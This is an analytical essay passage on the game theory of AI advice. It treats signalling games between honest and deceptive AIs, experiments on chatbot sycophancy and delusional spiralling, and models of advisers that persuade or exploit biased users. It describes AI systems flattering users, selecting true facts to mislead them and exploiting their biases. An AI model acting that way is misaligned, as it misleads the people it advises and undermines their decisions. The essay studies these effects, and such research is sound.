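Treating a difference in temptation as proof of honesty may be too strong. *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) proposes a milder test, called divinity, which requires only that an unexpected message not make the more tempted type seem relatively less likely than before. The user initially gave honesty a probability of 60%, so she must still give it at least 60% after the message. That is far above 1/21, so the equilibrium fails this test too. The trusting equilibrium passes all the tests, because an AI that already earns 2 or 1 cannot gain by recommending, however the user would interpret the recommendation.

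### Objections to the tests

*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) discusses Joseph Stiglitz's objection that the tests change what an unexpected message means but leave the meaning of every other message unchanged. In a version of Spence's game with two types of worker, the intuitive criterion always selects the equilibrium in which able workers get a costly education to stand out. It does so even when less able workers are so rare that employers would pay almost the full wage to anyone. An able worker who skipped education would be better off if employers treated everyone alike, but the test rules out such equal treatment.

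This objection is weak in the AI game. Suppose the user starts to trust data because she concludes, as D1 requires, that only honest AIs would send it. Deceptive AIs will then send data too, and the chance that it comes from an honest AI will fall from 100% to 60%. Her belief was too optimistic, but she should still trust data.

One of the approaches Wolitzky lists for avoiding the objection assumes that messages sometimes arrive garbled, so the user occasionally sees every possible message. Suppose a software fault strips the recommendation from 1% of reports, whichever type of AI sent them. When the user sees data alone, it will come from an honest AI 60% of the time, so she should trust it. Both types will then start sending data alone on purpose, so even a tiny fault rate ends the equilibrium.

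Under another approach, however, which Wolitzky takes from work by Tommaso Denti, the equilibrium survives. Here, looking at what the AI sent slightly lowers the user's payoff. If she expects every AI to send a recommendation, she has no reason to look and can give her doubting response without reading anything. An honest AI that switched to data would earn 0.5 instead of 0.7, because she would not notice the change. The equilibrium therefore depends on her inattention and doesn't require her to be suspicious of data.

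### Whether an honest AI would try sending data

The tests assume that the user reasons carefully about an event she has never seen. In *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, Fudenberg and He (2017) instead ask what she would learn if senders sometimes experimented. In their introductory example, a sender of high or low type can stay out, which ends the game, or come in and face a good or bad response. The high type always gains 1 more from coming in than the low type does. In one equilibrium, both types stay out because they expect a bad response. Like the equilibrium in the AI game, it passes the intuitive criterion but fails D1.

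Whether this equilibrium lasts depends on how patient the senders are. Each sender initially thinks a bad response is more likely than a good one, and can learn how the receiver responds only by entering. Senders who care only about the current period's payoff never enter, so nobody learns anything and the equilibrium persists. If senders are patient enough, the high type keeps entering until the receiver learns that entrants are often high types and responds well. With one set of starting beliefs, senders are patient enough if they value each period's payoff at 92% of the previous one's.

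The same reasoning shows why an honest AI has a stronger incentive to try sending data than a deceptive one. A failed attempt lowers the honest AI's payoff by 0.2, and a success raises it by 1.3. For the deceptive AI, a failure lowers the payoff by 0.5 and a success raises it by 0.3. Suppose each thinks there is a 10% chance that users trust data, and that a single attempt will reveal how all of them respond. The honest AI should try if it expects to advise at least two users, counting the first. The deceptive AI should try only if it expects to advise more than 15.

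Fudenberg and He prove a general result of this kind. They call one type more compatible with a message than another if it would strictly gain from sending the message whenever the other would be at least willing to send it. The more compatible type will send the message at least as often in the long run. If senders are patient and everyone plays for long enough, most receivers will not lower their estimate of that type's probability after seeing the message. In the AI game, the honest type is more compatible with data, so the user's estimate of honesty should not settle below 60% once AIs have experimented enough.

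That depends on the AI experimenting. A system that keeps learning in use might experiment, but one that its developers trained only once, on users who already doubted data, might never send data again. It would then behave like the impatient senders, and the users' distrust would last because the system would never test it.

Laboratory evidence gives the tests some support. Banks, Camerer and Porter (1994), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, found that participants tended to reach equilibria that passed the stricter tests, up to divinity. This counts against the equilibrium in which everyone recommends, which fails divinity. But they also concluded that outcomes depended on the game. Brandts and Holt (1993) changed the payoffs in simple signalling games without changing which equilibria existed, and with some payoffs participants more often ended up in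 the equilibrium that the tests reject. I therefore treat the tests as a reason to doubt the equilibrium in which everyone recommends, but not as a prediction that real users would escape it.

### A version in which distrust lasts

In the original game, a deceptive AI has no reason to send data that the user doubts, because it would earn 0.2 and can always earn 0.4 by recommending. The user's distrust can persist only if some deceptive AIs send data anyway. Raising their payoff for doubted data from 0.2 to 0.5, and changing nothing else, is enough to make this happen.

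The honest AI's condition for randomising is unchanged, and the deceptive AI's becomes

$$0.5+0.5x=0.7-0.3y$$

The solution is now $x=0.1$ and $y=0.5$, both valid probabilities. Both AIs are willing to randomise because each earns the same from data as from recommending. The honest AI earns $0.5+0.15=0.65$ from data and $0.7-0.05=0.65$ from recommending. The deceptive AI earns $0.5+0.05=0.55$ from data and $0.7-0.15=0.55$ from recommending.

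Out of 195 AIs, 117 would be honest and 78 deceptive. An honest AI sends data with probability 1/117 and a deceptive one with probability 10/39, so one honest AI and 20 deceptive ones would send data. An AI that sends data therefore has a 1/21 chance of being honest. The other 116 honest AIs and 58 deceptive ones would send a recommendation, so an AI that recommends has a 2/3 chance of being honest. These probabilities are exactly the user's thresholds, so she expects 0.381 after data and 0.333 after a recommendation, whichever response she gives.

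These are the probabilities that Swaminathan and Danks were aiming for. They come from the user's payoffs, which the change does not affect. An equilibrium in which everyone randomises exists for any value between about 0.36 and 0.65, not only 0.5.

On average, the user earns about 0.34 in this equilibrium. The trusting equilibrium still exists in the changed game and still gives her 1.32. There are six equilibria in all, again ignoring variations in responses to messages that nobody sends:

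| Honest AI sends data | Deceptive AI sends data | User trusts data | User trusts recommendations | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | Always | – | 1.32 |
| Never | Never | At most 13% | Never | 0.36 |
| Never | 25.0% | Never | 67% | 0.34 |
| Never | Always | Never | Always | 0.34 |
| 0.9% | 25.6% | 10% | 50% | 0.34 |
| 3.3% | Always | 7% | Always | 0.33 |

The equilibrium in the fifth row, in which everyone randomises, is fragile and shouldn't be called stable, even after the repair. Suppose the user's trust in data rises from 10% to 12%, while her trust in recommendations stays at 50%. The honest AI now earns 0.68 from giving data instead of 0.65, and the deceptive AI earns 0.56 instead of 0.55, so both prefer to give data. If all AIs switch to data, 60% of it will come from honest AIs and the user will trust it completely. If her trust in data instead falls to 8%,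 both types will prefer to recommend, and data will disappear.

In the fourth row, the user's distrust is much more stable. The honest AI always recommends, and the deceptive AI always sends data, so the user trusts every recommendation and doubts all data. The honest AI earns 0.6 and would earn only 0.5 if it sent data that she doubted. The deceptive AI earns 0.5 and would earn only 0.4 from a recommendation that she trusted. Because each AI would lose 0.1 by switching, a small change in the user's behaviour would not give either a reason to switch.

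Her distrust is also accurate, since every AI that sends data is deceptive. But this is true only because honest AIs have stopped sending data in response to her distrust. She always knows which type she is facing, yet she earns only about a quarter of what she would in the trusting equilibrium, where she can't tell. The honest AI gives her a recommendation worth 0.3, although its data would be worth 2 to her.

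The intuitive criterion and D1 do not apply to this equilibrium, because both messages are in use and Bayes' rule determines every belief. The equilibrium also survives the software fault. Of 1,000 AIs, 600 are honest and send recommendations, but the fault strips the recommendation from six of their reports, leaving only data. The other 400 are deceptive and send data. Only six of the 406 AIs that send data are then honest, or 1.5%, which is below the threshold of 1/21. The fault would have to affect more than one report in 30 before the user had reason to trust data.

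Fudenberg and He's condition no longer applies either. If the user doubts all data and trusts all recommendations, only the deceptive AI prefers data, so the honest AI is no longer the more compatible type. Even if honest AIs sometimes experiment, their data may be too rare among the deceptive AIs' data to change the user's mind.

Zeng proposes a criterion that does reject this equilibrium. The user compares whole equilibria, rather than looking only at unexpected messages, and asks which one the sender would prefer. Both types of AI earn more when both send data and the user trusts it, so she should interpret data as part of that equilibrium. The same comparison favours the trusting equilibrium over every other equilibrium in the table and over its one rival in the original game.

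That is a good argument for users who know the payoffs and can think the game through from the start, but it is less convincing for a user with a long record of data that came only from deceptive AIs. She would have to set that record aside because a better equilibrium was possible. If she did not, the payoff of an honest AI that had counted on her doing so would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The user and both types of AI would gain from moving to the trusting equilibrium, but none of them can bring about the move alone.

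### No bias to compensate for

Swaminathan and Danks present the game as an example of compensation, but the user has no bias. She knows the payoffs, updates her beliefs correctly and chooses her best response. Unlike the AI that advised the doctor who favoured surgery, this one does not distort anything to offset a user's errors. The message Data is the same whichever type sends it, and the two types differ only in their payoffs.

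The high rate of recommendation is also less reassuring than the paper suggests when it treats that rate as evidence that a compensating AI need not be unhelpful. The AIs recommend because the user doubts data, and in both versions of the game, every equilibrium that includes recommendations gives her a payoff of 0.36 or less, compared with 1.32 when the AI sends only data.

A model linking distrust to compensation for a user's bias would need a user who makes a systematic error, an AI that changes its reports to correct the error, and some reason for the user to suspect that other AIs change their reports for their own benefit. The first two are not enough, since the timid loan manager could know that the AI shades its reports and still decide correctly. Distrust of raw output can sustain itself once honest AIs have stopped sending it, but it isn't inevitable in either version of the game.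 Neither version shows that correcting a user's bias would cause this distrust.

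## Advice tilted towards what the user already believes

Chatbots often agree with their users more than the facts warrant, a tendency known as sycophancy. A system can learn to shade its advice towards the user's leaning in this way when its reward depends on her approval. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that sycophancy can also arise without any reward for agreement, for example because users check surprising answers more often.

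A user who knows that the adviser tilts its advice towards her beliefs can discount what she reads. How much of the adviser's knowledge she can recover this way depends on how it tilts the advice.

### Subtracting the tilt

The simplest model in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) has two users with opposite leanings who consult the same AI. Suppose each has to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. The bold user thinks $700 should go into the fund, and the cautious user thinks $300. The AI's own estimate of the best amount, $s$, is $500.

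The AI's payoff from reporting $m$ is $-(m-s)^2+2\beta d m$, where $s$ is the AI's estimate and $d$ is $+1$ for the bold user and $-1$ for the cautious one. The first term penalises departures from the estimate, and the second rewards reports shifted in the direction of the user's bias. The AI's best report is $m=s+\beta d$. If $\beta$ is 100, the AI tells the bold user $600 and the cautious user $400.

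This payoff depends on what the AI reports, not on what the user decides. The AI therefore gains nothing by exaggerating more when the user starts to discount its reports, so the two don't escalate as the bank and the lenient loan manager do.

Each user subtracts the tilt she expects, $\bar\beta$, and mixes the result with her own estimate $\mu$:

$$a=(1-w)\,\mu+w\,(m-\bar\beta d)$$

The weight $w$ increases with her uncertainty about her own estimate and decreases with her uncertainty about the AI's accuracy or the size of its tilt. If she knows the tilt exactly and trusts the AI's estimate as much as her own, $w$ is 0.5. The bold user then reads the AI's $600 as $500 and decides on $600, halfway between $500 and her own estimate of $700. The cautious user reads the AI's $400 as $500 and decides on $400, halfway between $500 and her own estimate of $300. The gap between the two users shrinks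 from $400 to $200.

For the general formula, let $\Delta\mu$ be the initial gap. When one decision is subtracted from the other, $s$ cancels, because both users received the same estimate underneath the tilt. The final gap is $(1-w)\Delta\mu+2w(\beta-\bar\beta)$, so advice changes the gap by

$$w\,[\,2(\beta-\bar\beta)-\Delta\mu\,]$$

Only the unexpected part of the tilt, $\beta-\bar\beta$, pushes the users apart. It counts twice because the AI pushes them in opposite directions. The table applies the formula to the two investors.

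| Actual tilt | Expected tilt | Bold user invests | Cautious user invests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 300 | 300 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 200 | 100 | 650 | 350 | 300 |
| 100 | 0 | 650 | 350 | 300 |
| 200 | 0 | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| 300 | 0 | 750 | 250 | 500 |

The last three rows describe users who take the advice at face value. Even these users' beliefs move closer together unless the tilt is at least half the initial gap, because the advice informs both users about the same fact.

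The tilt is harmless only if the user knows its size. Suppose her own estimate and the AI's each have a standard deviation of $200, and her estimate of the tilt has a standard deviation of $100. She still subtracts the right amount on average, but her weight on the advice falls from 0.50 to 0.44, so she learns less from it.

### An experiment with 30 decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included dividing money between savings and a stock fund, giving to a stranger, estimating a tax bill and choosing how many dull counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes first. The opening message, which they could edit, told the chatbot their leaning.

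The baseline version of the chatbot imitated consumer products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". Both versions ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each participant went through all three conditions in random order, without being told which version was which.

To measure the slant, the researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the options and had another language model record which ones came up in each conversation. The baseline chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. With the extra instruction, the difference was 58.7 points.

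The baseline chatbot nevertheless brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The table gives the gap between their average decisions in standard deviations.

| | No chat | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between opposite leanings | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change from no chat | – | −0.22 | −0.03 |

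Both groups moved towards the middle by about the same amount. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of them the change was at least marginally significant. The gap widened by a marginally significant amount in only one task, on how much to pay for coffee. The effect did not differ detectably between moral and non-moral decisions, or between those with a correct answer and those without one.

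The more sycophantic chatbot removed nearly all of this convergence, and the remaining 0.03 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Slant therefore affected participants. The result also counts against the idea that obvious flattery backfires by making people rethink, since more flattery should then have produced more convergence.

One conversation shows that a chatbot can be agreeable and still informative. A participant was leaning towards taking on many counting jobs. The baseline chatbot said this could increase earnings, but it also warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than expected and calculated that 20 jobs would take 20 to 40 minutes. When it learned that the participant could not back out, it suggested a smaller number. The participant chose ten.

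The sycophantic chatbot brought people closer together, but 82% of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields had forecast that it would push them apart. Only 10% forecast convergence at least as large as the actual effect, which was 0.13 on the slightly different measure used for this comparison. The researchers had just answered survey questions about sycophancy, which may have made them expect more harm from it.

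On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny, but they go against the worry that competition for users will make chatbots ever more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them raised more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three quarters were less slanted than the baseline chatbot, and slant has not trended upward since 2024.

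### Did participants discount the slant?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people are used to sycophantic chatbots and correct for a normal amount of slant, so only the extra slant influenced them. They infer this correction from the pattern of decisions rather than observing it, and their formula allows a different explanation.

Suppose the tilt in each version was proportional to its measured slant. The formula produces the observed changes of −0.22 and −0.03 if participants fully expected the baseline tilt and gave the chatbot a weight of 0.21, but also if they took everything at face value and gave it a weight of 0.38. If participants discounted the advice for the tilt they expected, the baseline sycophancy did no harm. If they took the advice at face value, an even-handed chatbot would have narrowed the gap by 0.39, so the sycophancy eliminated almost half of the possible effect.

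The best evidence for discounting comes from people who use AI tools at least weekly. Their decisions converged more than other people's ($p=0.02$), as the model predicts if users learn from experience to correct for the tilt in the advice. However, weekly users also found the conversations considerably more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight, which would also increase convergence.

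A longer experiment could separate the two explanations. If people used only the more sycophantic chatbot for several weeks, users who discount its advice should get used to its tilt, and their convergence should return to about 0.22. Users who take the advice at face value would stay at 0.03. In the actual experiment, the versions alternated at random, so participants had little chance to adapt to either.

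Conversations with the chatbot still helped in tasks with a correct answer, where errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a baseline conversation than without one. Convergence was larger when the chatbot stated more objective facts, though this is only a correlation. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake, as in politics.

### When reports respond less to the facts

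*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that is better informed than the user. Its objective includes both accuracy and her perceived welfare, which gives it a reason to tilt its advice towards what she would like to believe. Sophisticated users anticipate the tilt and filter out its predictable political part, as they do in Conlon and Schwardmann's model. But they still learn less, because the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the true state of the world.

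A constant shift adds the same amount to every report, so subtracting it recovers the adviser's estimate. When reports respond less strongly to the adviser's estimates, the differences between them shrink. Suppose an AI starts at $500 and moves its report only a quarter of the way to its own estimate. An estimate of $700 becomes a report of $550, and an estimate of $300 becomes $450. If the reports are exact numbers and the user knows the rule, she can recover each estimate by multiplying the report's distance from $500 by four.

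Chatbot advice is rarely that exact. Suppose chance differences in wording typically move the figure the user takes away by about $100 in either direction. She has to multiply by four to undo the compression, which turns a $100 error into a $400 one. The table shows her remaining uncertainty about the best amount as a standard deviation. As before, her estimate and the AI's each start with a standard deviation of $200.

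| Response to the AI's own estimate | Uncertainty with exact reports | Uncertainty with wording errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full | $141 | $149 |
| Half | $141 | $163 |
| A quarter | $141 | $183 |
| None | $200 | $200 |

The example is much simpler than Egorov and Sonin's model, but it shows why a user who understands the AI perfectly may still lose information. Rounding would have a similar effect, as it did when the bank's display showed two different applicants as 0%.

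Users who underestimate the AI's incentive fare worse in Egorov and Sonin's model. They mistake political accommodation for information, so their preferences distort their factual beliefs and they become polarised. Better-informed users receive advice that is more informative and less tilted. Greater sophistication can improve how users interpret the advice while making the advice itself worse.

Their most surprising result is that the distortion matters most when what a user wants to believe differs from what she already believes, and least when the two match. By this result, a voter who wants a tax cut to be affordable but suspects it isn't is at greater risk than one who wants it to be affordable and already believes it is, although discussions of echo chambers usually focus on the second kind. A plausible reason is that the AI has less to gain from tilting its advice when the user already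 believes what she wants to.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured slant by sending chatbots pairs of messages with the same facts but opposite leanings. This shows how far a leaning moves the advice, but not whether the advice responds less to the facts. Measuring that directly would require changing the facts while keeping the leaning the same, which researchers often cannot do with political questions. Egorov and Sonin show that researchers can instead recover the AI's responsiveness by varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently. The leanings in the 30-task experiment may have mixed preferences with beliefs, since a participant who leaned towards the stock fund may have liked risk or expected high returns.

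### Evidence that repeats the user's guess

In an extreme case, the adviser's report doesn't depend on the facts at all. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse a chatbot that is given the user's guess and supplies examples of what she would see if the guess were right. She wrongly assumes that the examples are a representative sample, but otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

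Suppose many users each think there is a 70% chance that a diet works. If it works, 80% of studies will be favourable, and if it doesn't, 20% will be. The users tell the chatbot their guesses, and 70% guess that the diet works. The chatbot produces a favourable study 80% of the time for those users and 20% of the time for the rest. As a result, 62% of users see a favourable study and raise their estimate to 90%, while 38% see an unfavourable one and lower it to 37%. The average estimate is still 70%, whether or not the diet works.

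Batista and Griffiths prove in general that the average belief after the conversation equals the average belief before it, so users as a group get no closer to the truth. With representative studies of a diet that doesn't work, the average would have fallen to 48% after one study.

Individual users become more certain. Someone who keeps guessing that the diet works and sees three favourable studies will be 99% sure of it. If the conversations go on long enough, about 70% of users will become almost certain that the diet works and 30% almost certain that it doesn't, whether or not it does. A sophisticated user would recognise that the studies only reflected her own guess, ignore them and stay at 70%. She would avoid false confidence but still learn nothing about the diet.

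Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received more sequences from a chatbot running GPT-5.1 and revised their guesses, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also fits other rules, such as "increases by 2". Someone with that guess might next see 8-10-12, which fits it, or 2-8-14, which doesn't.

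| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 with no instruction to agree affected people about as much as a chatbot told to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants' thinking but was not told which sequences to show, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the flattering tone. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments also predicted people's decisions better than flattery did.

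The difference in discovery rates between people who saw sequences that contradicted their guess and those who saw sequences that fitted it was not statistically significant. The much larger difference between random sequences and the default chatbot was significant, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16% of the people who saw random sequences but only 2% of those who saw confirming ones, so the drop of 56.8 points may be somewhat inaccurate.

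The default chatbot looks harmful here and helpful in the 30-task experiment partly because the comparisons differ. Batista and Griffiths compared it with better-chosen examples, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no chatbot. A slanted adviser can be worse than an even-handed one and still better than none. Participants in the number puzzle also got all their new evidence from the chatbot, whereas those in the 30-task experiment had a full description of the decision.

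### True facts and users who have been warned

Press reports have described people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. One of them, an accountant named Eugene Torres, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was sycophantic, but his delusion continued. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to test whether perfectly rational users could become deluded in the same way.

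The simulated user starts out undecided between a true and a false claim. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, and the more strongly she believes a claim, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. With probability $\pi$, it says whatever best supports her opinion, and otherwise it picks one of the facts at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of $\pi$ and counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

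A naive user, who assumes that the chatbot is even-handed, ends up deluded half the time if the chatbot always agrees with her and can make up facts. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowers her risk, but the risk is still higher than with an even-handed chatbot, even when $\pi$ is only 0.1.

True facts can mislead her because the chatbot chooses which ones she sees. If she voices the false claim, a chatbot that always agrees will show her a misleading fact unless both available facts point to the truth, so she sees a misleading fact 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an even-handed chatbot. She treats each misleading fact as 1.5 to 1 evidence for the false claim, so she drifts further towards it and voices it more often.

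Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates $\pi$ as she goes along. She spirals much less often. With a chatbot that makes up facts, her risk is above the even-handed level only when $\pi$ is between 0.1 and 0.5, because a more sycophantic chatbot is easier to detect. With one that states only true facts, her risk is elevated for every $\pi$ from 0.2 upwards, probably because it is harder to notice that facts have been selected than that they have been made up. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that put $\pi$ between 50% and 70% for a range of leading models.

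The paper's title makes the danger to rational users sound greater than it is. The dramatic results come from the naive user, who follows Bayes' rule but has a false belief about the chatbot. If the informed user starts undecided and is right about how the chatbot might behave, probability theory implies that she can become 99% sure of a false claim in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of $\pi$ she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that this could still be many people if a billion use chatbots, but the rate is far below half.

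Real users may do worse than the informed user because they do not always want to discount the advice. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even desirable.

The main obstacle for a user who does want to discount slanted advice is not knowing how strong the slant is. Suppose she knows for certain that a chatbot reports one of two true facts and always picks one that supports her belief if it can. She will then treat a supporting fact as only 1.3 to 1 evidence for her belief. An opposing fact counts as 2.25 to 1 against it, because she sees one only when both facts oppose her belief. With these corrections, she learns faster on average than from an even-handed chatbot that reports one of the facts at random. Telling her how often a chatbot slants its answers would therefore help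 her more than warning her that it sometimes does.

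## Exploiting a bias instead of correcting it

An adviser that knows its user's bias can also use it for its own ends. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) describes an online marketplace that warns merchants about orders that may be fraudulent. After a warning, a merchant can ship the order anyway or first ask for more verification, which is costly for her. The marketplace also cares about buyers' trust in the site as a whole, so it wants more checks than she does. In the simplest version of the model, it wants her to check every order.

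### Persuading a user who knows the rule

The adviser that earned a fee on every loan gained by committing itself to a reporting rule in advance. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses such commitment in general. In its example, a prosecutor chooses which tests an investigation will include but must report the full results. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the prosecutor can choose tests that incriminate all 30 and another 30 who are innocent. A judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence will convict all 60, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

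The marketplace can do the same. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 orders are fraudulent, and the merchant checks an order if she thinks fraud is at least 50% likely. The system flags the 100 fraudulent orders and 100 honest ones. Half the flagged orders are fraudulent, so she checks all 200, or 20% of orders.

Her threshold of 50% implies that a needless check is as bad for her as a missed fraud, so the share of orders she handles correctly measures how well she does. With the flags, she handles 90% correctly, because she checks 100 honest orders. Without them, she would ship everything, miss 100 frauds and also get 90% right. The flags contain information she could use, but the marketplace gets all the benefit.

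### A user who reacts too little

The merchant in Pan and colleagues' model moves only part of the way from her prior belief $\mu_0$ to the correct belief $\nu$:

$$\hat\nu=(1-\alpha)\mu_0+\alpha\nu$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, she follows Bayes' rule, and if it is 0, she ignores the evidence. With a threshold of $q$, she acts only if the correct probability is at least

$$\mu_0+\frac{q-\mu_0}{\alpha}$$

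For a merchant who moves halfway, this is $0.1+0.4/0.5=0.9$. The system can now add only 11 honest orders to the 100 fraudulent ones, so she checks about 11% of orders and gets 98.9% right.

| $\alpha$ | Fraud rate needed among flagged orders | Orders she checks | Orders she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 11.1% | 98.9% |
| 0.44 | 100% | 10.0% | 100% |
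| Below 0.44 | – | 0% | 90.0% |

Underreaction protects her because the marketplace has to offer better evidence to persuade her. She does best when $\alpha$ is 4/9, or about 0.44, because only perfectly accurate flags will then persuade her. Below that, even proof of fraud won't persuade her, and she gains nothing from the system.

Pan and colleagues prove that persuasion cannot leave a user who underweights evidence worse off than no advice, however many states and actions there are. This is because her belief lies between her prior and the correct belief. If evidence changes her decision even when she underweights it, the same evidence at full weight supports that change more strongly. Any change she makes is therefore justified, though she may keep her original decision when she should change it.

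The proof assumes that the merchant knows the adviser's rule and the true prior, and that she never overreacts. If she shifted her belief twice as far as she should, she would treat a 30% chance of fraud as 50%. The system could then flag 233 honest orders along with the 100 fraudulent ones, and she would judge only 76.7% of orders correctly, which is worse than having no system.

In the fraud example, the merchant also benefits from the marketplace's knowledge of her bias. If the marketplace designed its flags for a Bayesian, a merchant who updates only halfway would read each flag as a 30% chance of fraud and never act. With more than two possible actions, the adviser's knowledge of the bias can help or hurt the user. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the prior is again 0.1, and the user takes a mild action at a belief of 20% and a drastic one at 50%. The adviser prefers the drastic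 action. If it thinks she is Bayesian, it offers evidence that would raise a Bayesian's belief to 50%.

When the evidence justifies a belief of 50%, a user who moves only a third of the way from her prior to that belief ends up at 23%, takes the mild action and earns 0.30 on average. An adviser that knew her bias would realize it could not persuade her to take the drastic action. It would offer evidence that justifies only 40%, just enough for the mild action, and her average payoff would fall to 0.25. A user who moves only a fifth of the way to 50% ends up at 18% and does nothing, so she is better off if the adviser knows her bias and strengthens the evidence to 60%.

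### Biases that help the adviser

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis to a large class of mistaken users, those whose belief after a message depends only on their prior and on what a Bayesian would believe. Their mistakes can include underreaction, some forms of base-rate neglect and some kinds of wishful thinking.

The adviser can find its best rule from a graph of its payoff against the correct probability. For the merchant who moves halfway, the payoff is 0 up to a probability of 0.9 and 1 from there on. The adviser then draws the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph, which here rises in a straight line from 0 to the top of the step at 0.9 and then stays flat. The curve's height at the prior of 0.1 is $0.1/0.9$, or 11%, which is the share of orders that she checks.

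A firm that advertises its product faces a similar problem. In the 2020 draft of their paper, de Clippel and Zhang consider a buyer who mixes the correct belief about the product with a fixed prejudice. Suppose the product costs $60 and is equally likely to be worth any amount between $0 and $100 to her. If she is Bayesian, the firm recommends the product whenever its value is above $20 and tells her nothing else. A recommended product is worth $60 to her on average, so she buys it and on average gains nothing.

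If she gives 25% weight to the idea that the product is worthless, the recommended products must be worth $80 on average to persuade her. The firm then has to recommend only products worth more than $60, which are exactly the ones she should buy, and her average gain rises to $8. If the weight exceeds 40%, nothing can persuade her. A prejudice in the product's favour hurts her. If she gives 20% weight to the idea that it is worth the full $100, she buys even when the advertisement contains no information, and she loses $10 on average.

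Senkov and Kerman (2024) reach a related conclusion in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* about a user who overlooks a connection between two facts. The mistake benefits him only if it leads him to underestimate the likelihood of the states in which he and the adviser want the same thing.

A bias that makes a user harder to persuade can help the adviser. De Clippel and Zhang describe an employee, Abe, who gathers evidence on whether his manager should start a new venture. If she becomes more than 80% sure that it will succeed, she will give the job to his colleague Bob, under whom both gains and losses would be larger. Abe therefore gives a Bayesian manager evidence that makes her only 80% sure. If she instead moves 90% of the way from her prior belief to the Bayesian one, he can safely offer evidence that would make a Bayesian 83% sure, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30. De Clippel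 and Zhang prove that, for any two invertible updating rules in their class, which one the adviser prefers depends on the payoffs.

An adviser benefits most from a user who believes whatever it reports. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a less extreme case, in which the user takes displayed probabilities at face value but the adviser may depart from the true frequencies only by a small average amount. If the adviser's payoff depends only on what the user does, it may do best by exaggerating high probabilities, understating low ones, and reporting those in the middle accurately.

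Suppose the marketplace displays probabilities and is allowed an average error of two percentage points. It can show "50%" for 240 orders, of which 100 (42%) are fraudulent. The merchant checks all 240 and gets 86% of all orders right. Even this small tolerance for error leaves her worse off than no advice would.

### Learning the bias from her actions

An adviser can learn how a user responds from her past decisions, whether its goal is to correct her bias or exploit it. Pan and colleagues' adviser is not given $\alpha$ and observes only whether she acts. Overestimating how accurate its flags must be reduces her checks much less than underestimating it. If the merchant needs flags that are right 90% of the time, flags that are right 95% of the time still work and reduce her checks only from 11.1% to 10.5% of orders. Flags that are right 85% of the time lead to no checks.

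Pan and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with evidence that is certain to be strong enough and weakens it step by step until she stops responding. It then returns to the last strength that worked and continues in much smaller steps. Its total loss over $T$ interactions, compared with an adviser that knew $\alpha$ from the start, grows in proportion to $\log\log T$, so squaring the number of interactions adds only a constant to the loss. For an ordinary search, which halves the range of possible values each time, their bound grows with $\log T$. They prove that no method can improve on the $\log\log T$ rate.

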